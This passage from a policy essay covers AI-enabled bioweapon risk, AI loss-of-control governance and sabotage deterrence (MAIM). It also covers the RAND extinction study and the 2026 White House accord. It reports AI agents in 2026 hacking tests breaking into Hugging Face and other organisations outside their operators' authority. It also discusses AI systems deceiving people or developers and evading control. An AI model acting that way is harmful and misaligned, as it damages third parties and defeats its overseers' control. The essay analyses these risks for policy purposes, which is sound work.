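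Governments could also test models before release. Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. In the United States these reviews are voluntary. They would also do little about models that foreign companies give away, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese ones lacked comparable protections. The Munich participants preferred managed access, in which only researchers who prove their identity and purpose can use the most dangerous tools, and rated it moderately to highly effective. They were less confident about filters built into biological design tools, which one participant said "aren't very good".

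Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants governments to agree in advance on what would make them act. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. A briefing could have led to billions of dollars of spending within days. Panjabi's team had already decided that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

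For AI he proposes three triggers:

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| A non-expert uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening of DNA suppliers and laboratories |

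This would reduce the temptation to treat every alarming demonstration as an emergency. Casagrande's test tubes would not have met any of the three conditions. But the actions don't fit the triggers well, because most of the actions are precautions that have to be in place beforehand. Nobody can trace a dangerous order unless the tracing system already exists. The triggers also lack numerical thresholds. A government could set one for hands-on skill by repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with each new generation of models and deciding in advance that, say, a threefold increase in completed work would make screening compulsory. The trial would need many more than 153 participants, or easier tasks, to detect that change reliably.

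### Defences that also work against natural outbreaks

While DNA screening, model testing and managed access do nothing about a virus that jumps from an animal to a person, early detection, vaccines and hospital capacity help whatever the cause of an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study, gives them a central place. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and Matheny was one of the study's advisers. The study covers prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Its strategy is to discourage attackers by making the country so quick to detect an outbreak and recover from it that an attack would achieve little.

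Deterrence through resilience might work on a government that wants a military advantage. It is less likely to work on a group like KILL-9, which wants as many deaths as possible and would probably attack a less resilient country instead. Whether the spending is called deterrence hardly matters, though, if it also saves lives when deterrence fails.

RAND's assessment for Congress gives a 1 percent annual chance of a severe influenza pandemic, which implies almost 60,000 expected deaths a year. For a rough comparison, suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic like the one in Munich, which adds 6,000. Screening that halved the chance of an attack would save 3,000 expected lives a year. Better detection and vaccines that cut deaths from both kinds of pandemic by a tenth would save 6,600, about 6,000 of them from influenza. Screening would save more only if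 the annual chance of an attack were above about 1 in 4,000.

Screening is also much cheaper than detection and vaccines, so a sensible government would pay for all three. Even somebody who doubts the claims about AI and biological weapons has good reason to pay for detection and vaccines. CNAS (2024) found that experts who disagreed about bioterrorism agreed more readily that American defences were inadequate against large outbreaks of any origin.

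*Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi 2026) argues that Washington confuses pandemics with bioweapons. Planners should allow for the fact that an attacker can release a pathogen in several cities at once or design it to defeat an existing vaccine, as with KILL-9, which overcame people's immunity to the original virus. But in the Munich scenario, fewer than 10,000 people had died when investigators identified the group, and almost all of the 60 million deaths came over the next year, while the world waited for a vaccine. Speeding up the vaccine would have saved most lives in that year, as it would in a natural pandemic.

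### What the United States has been spending

American policy has not followed that logic. According to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, federal spending on biosecurity peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, and the Trump administration then proposed further cuts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of the Biden administration, but at times had nobody working solely on it under Trump. The Trump administration removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office, then revived the office in spring 2026 when Ebola was spreading in Africa.

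The health department also cut funding for vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including H5N1. That August it announced the end of 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, and the department put $500 million into an older technology that uses whole, inactivated viruses. Manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine as soon as they have a new virus's genetic sequence, but to make a whole-virus vaccine they must first grow the virus. The budget request for 2026 also proposed cutting the national programme that monitors sewage for viruses from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

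The administration disputes that it has neglected the danger. A White House official called its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks "clear and ongoing". The Pentagon is using AI to speed up work on antibodies, and OpenAI has briefed officials from half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, thinks the cuts have "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

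A public health economist could object to the vaccine cuts without mentioning AI or terrorism. If the 22 cancelled projects would have reduced deaths from pandemic influenza by 1 percent for ten years, they would have saved about 6,000 expected lives worldwide. At $500 million, that is roughly $83,000 per life. The 1 percent is a guess, but even a hundredth of that reduction would have met the standard of about $9 million per life that US agencies often use.

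## Government responses to loss of control over AI

Loss of control over an AI system means that its operators cannot reliably stop or correct it. Someone who uses AI to design a virus, by contrast, is still in control of the AI. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in Science, warned that loss of control could be irreversible and criticized governments for barely addressing systems that act on their own. The US government began to address such systems that year.

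### From testing to racing

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to arrange voluntary tests of the most powerful models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. Officials could then look for loss of control in each new model without having to estimate how likely it was. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

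President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and had officials review everything done under it. The review covered the national security memorandum on AI, which the order had called for, and it is unclear how much of the memorandum still applies. The AI Safety Institute continues under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in its title. It states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The plan also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, more government testing of frontier models, and adding AI to the procedures for responding to cyber incidents. The recommendations were for federal agencies and placed no duties on the companies.

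The administration has since returned to testing. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of what they could do in cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Biden had asked for something similar 20 months earlier. But the administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

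### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 a three-person RAND team led by Michael Vermeer published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer doubted that such figures helped policymakers. His team asked only whether an AI system that tried to kill everyone could succeed, which security analysts would call a study of capability rather than intent.

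The findings below come from Vermeer's article and from the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | What the AI system would have to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launch the world's 12,000 or so warheads, or trick people into launching them | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemics | Design, make and spread several pathogens, then reach the survivors | Could not be ruled out |
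| Deliberate heating of the planet | Secretly make a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would bring it about |

Nuclear war would be catastrophic, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and cold to kill everyone. Pathogens come closer to doing so, but one that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the diseases would have to kill all but one person in two million, and many communities would have cut themselves off by then. The last scenario involves gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount needed to cause extinction weighs less than the plastic people produce each year.

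The team concluded that in each case the AI system would need four things to succeed: extinction as its objective, control of physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. It also thought that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The need for four separate things is less reassuring if they might arrive together. Suppose, hypothetically, that each had a 1 in 10 chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But a large advance in capability might supply everything except the objective at once, and then the chance would be about 1 in 100. RAND's team gave no such figures.

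The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study had asked the wrong question. The group argues that conquerors rarely need to kill the whole population. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01 percent. An AI system that had taken power, the group argues, could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

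The group is right that humanity could lose control much more easily than it could go extinct, and a government would want to prevent the loss of control even if everyone survived it. The Dutch example is weaker because the German army had already invaded by the time of the bombing, and the Dutch knew it could destroy more cities. An AI system would need an equivalent of that army, and RAND's conditions about physical systems and human helpers largely concern how it might get one.

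Vermeer opposes halting AI development. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, as would those RAND had favoured in its assessment for Congress.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat in itself. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state's rivals have reason to stop it from building such a system, because the state would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system and could dominate them if it kept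 control.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats escalate from spying and covert interference in a model's training to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical attacks. They want governments to make this order of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

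The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everybody can see, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival finishes developing superintelligence, based on its judgment of how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats this difficulty as one of the main limits of the analogy, but finds much of value in Cold War thinking.

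A hypothetical example shows how much sabotage depends on good intelligence. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects cross a line that would justify sabotage, and spies correctly identify 90 percent of those but also wrongly accuse 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 acceptable ones, so about two thirds of the attacks would hit countries that had followed the rules, giving them less reason to keep doing so.

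The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work. Its paper *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption behind MAIM, that there is a level of progress that spies can detect and sabotage can still interrupt before superintelligence arrives. That level may not exist if the last steps are quick or need little computing power. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Unlike MAIM, his proposal relies on a treaty that defines violations.

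*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that mutual sabotage never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. A state that expects sabotage may hide its data centres, which gives its rival a reason to attack before it loses sight of them. Defenders reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence would create these tensions anyway, since no superpower would do nothing while another took an unbeatable lead. They are probably right that the danger exists even without the proposal. But a state that announces it will attack on suspicion still makes a mistaken attack more likely, unless it can also monitor its rival well enough to avoid one.

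In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. His approach has the advantage that a false alarm does little harm.

MAIM might discourage a government from racing towards superintelligence. But, as Danzig had pointed out, deterrence does not prevent accidents, such as one during a test that nobody thought worth sabotaging.

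### The 2026 break-ins

Accidents of that kind happened in 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a wave of breaches by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the best-known breach, in July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

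Many agents took part in that attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The agents clearly acted outside their operators' authority. OpenAI contained them, but only after it realised on 20 July that they were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

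The break-ins fit Danzig's prediction of accidents with new military technology, and they should raise estimates of how often AI agents will enter systems without permission. They can't be turned into a general rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ran without trouble, and because agents in a hacking test are more likely to hack than agents doing other work, such as booking flights.

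Estimating the chance that a break-in leads to catastrophe is harder still. Suppose there have been ten break-ins, none of them catastrophic. If each had a 26 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten in a row without one would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The record is therefore consistent with almost any probability from zero to about one in four. A hundred break-ins without a catastrophe would lower the upper limit to about 3 percent, but only if the later agents were no more capable than the earlier ones. There is also no sign that any of these agents had a goal of killing people, controlled physical systems or could have kept running without human help, so the break-ins provide little evidence about most of RAND's four conditions.

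People in the AI industry exchange estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both estimate 10 percent may therefore disagree a great deal about how likely extinction is.

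### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining access in unexpected ways. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a committee of independent board members would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any faults.

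The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that some commentators questioned how strict and clear the controls were, and that the controls do not seem to apply to the rest of the industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set deadlines for their promises at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for setting up controls by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. These deadlines make it possible to see whether the companies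 have done what they said, but it will be harder to tell whether the checks are any good, because each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor.

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to make sure America continues to lead the world in AI. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had already opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

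The Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it weakens as the harm grows, because no company can pay more than it owns. US agencies often value a life at about $9 million, so a million deaths would come to about $9 trillion. Liability would give a company worth $1 trillion reason to guard against only about a ninth of that loss.

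### Deaths and dollars in state law

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage from a single incident. The harm must come about in one of several ways, including a model helping with weapons or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had a similar threshold, in 2025 and later revised it to follow California's law more closely. The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

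People who use the word "catastrophe" about AI can mean very different amounts of harm:

| Where the definition appears | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York's bill as first passed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| The 2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale |
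| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad |
| The federal Act of 2022 | Serious harm to human civilisation worldwide |

A bad hotel fire could meet California's casualty threshold, whereas the federal Act would not cover most wars. The low figure suits a law that companies must follow and courts must apply, because nobody could enforce a rule that took effect only after civilisation had been set back. But readers can learn very little about extinction from the catastrophic risk report that a developer files under the law. California's threshold is also lower for casualties than for property damage. If each life is valued at $9 million, 50 lives are worth $450 million, less than half the property damage that counts as a catastrophe.

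California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not have to be reported as a loss of control. It might have to be reported under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests the developer designed to provoke the deception.

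### Whether to slow down

Supporters of racing see the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with points. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if it does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

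They argue that this leaves out the danger that racing poses to the country doing it. They do not put a number on the danger, but if it takes 1.5 points off the payoff from racing, for example, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Racing against a racing rival is still better than holding back (0.5 against 0). A country should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The choice depends on what each government believes about the other, and talks and inspections can change those beliefs.

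Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers that include AI systems seizing power, people using AI to seize power, and a preventive war to stop a rival from winning the AI race. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. The two also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, or that China is racing in the way Americans fear.

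One objection to slowing AI development is that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. This counts against a ban on all research, but much less against a pause that lets researchers keep studying existing models.

Vermeer objected that halting AI makes sense only if people care little about its benefits. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent halt, but a short pause would sacrifice much less. Suppose that AI will save a million lives a year through better medicine. A pause that delayed this by one year would lose a million lives. It would save as many, on average, if it made the death of all eight billion people less likely by 1 in 8,000. Even people who care a great deal about the benefits could accept a pause if they had some reason to think it would reduce the risk by that much.

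The US government's main objection to pausing AI development is that a pause would help China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, argues that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. The institute also argues that arms control does not suit AI, because inspectors can count missiles, but AI is a general-purpose technology and its importance lies in the industry behind it. Domestically, Ferguson has warned that large companies may use safety as a reason to lobby for rules that keep out their competitors.

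The argument about China is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against an agreement that both countries could verify. The comparison with missiles has some merit here because, although software is easy to hide, the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are harder to conceal.

Others at RAND would prepare for trouble however fast AI develops. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to human-level AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging incidents may become routine. He would judge a country's success by the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, which a health economist would call net benefit. This measure works well for frequent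 incidents whose harm can be added up, but poorly for one that kills everyone.

### Chinese accounts and the incident channel

Chinese institutions describe much the same danger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication among catastrophic and existential risks. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge jointly led the programme that produced it, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and other mostly Chinese organisations. It does not claim to represent any government.

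The study ranks loss of control over AI below fraud and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems, because those are already doing harm, while the conditions that might lead to a catastrophe are poorly understood. A public health agency would normally rank them the same way. But the study makes an exception for harm that would be widespread and hard to reverse, and calls for precautions in advance. It says developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds beforehand, and make sure that people can take over or shut the system down. American companies have made similar promises. The study leaves out military AI, where the fear of falling behind is likely to be strongest.

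The United States and China differ more on who should be in charge. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations and blames export controls for a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes cooperation harder. The United States uses such controls to keep advanced chips from China, so China would gain from their removal. That gain is a reason to be careful with the proposal, but it has no bearing on whether the technical worries are sincere.

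In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, it would look like a deliberate attack to officials in Beijing, and a quick explanation might stop them from retaliating. But the US government can explain only what it knows. In July, OpenAI took a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, and a Chinese victim might not wait that long.

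### Reporting break-ins like cases of disease

Health agencies learn about outbreaks because doctors and laboratories are legally required to report certain diseases. Similarly, the International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. Governments sometimes report late because a report may lead to travel bans and lost trade. An AI company that reports a break-in risks lawsuits and lost customers, so a voluntary reporting system will probably miss the most important incidents.

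Few countries have anything comparable for AI. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A count is also useful only if everyone counts the same thing. Epidemiologists agree on a case definition, which sets out the symptoms and test results that make a patient a suspected or confirmed case. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The World Internet Conference counts events that lead to consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property, while California's category for loss of control requires death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face is an incident only under the first definition. Somebody also has to decide whether an attack by many agents is one incident or many.

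According to the World Internet Conference's 2025 study, recorded AI incidents rose almost twentyfold, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects these incidents from news reports, so part of the rise must reflect the growing use of AI and journalists' growing interest in it. If use also grew twentyfold, the risk to each user may not have changed.

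Outbreak investigators usually work for a public agency and can require hospitals to hand over records. The White House accord instead relies on auditors the companies hire themselves. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but its lawyers look for unfair or deceptive conduct, not for the reasons so many AI agents joined an attack.

Excellent surveillance would show whether AI agents were becoming harder to control, even though it could not establish the probability of a catastrophe. To measure this, companies would have to report how many hours their agents work as well as how often they break out. If one model's agents break out ten times in 100 million hours of work and the next model's break out five times in 10 million hours, the number of breakouts has halved, but the rate has risen from one to five per 10 million hours.
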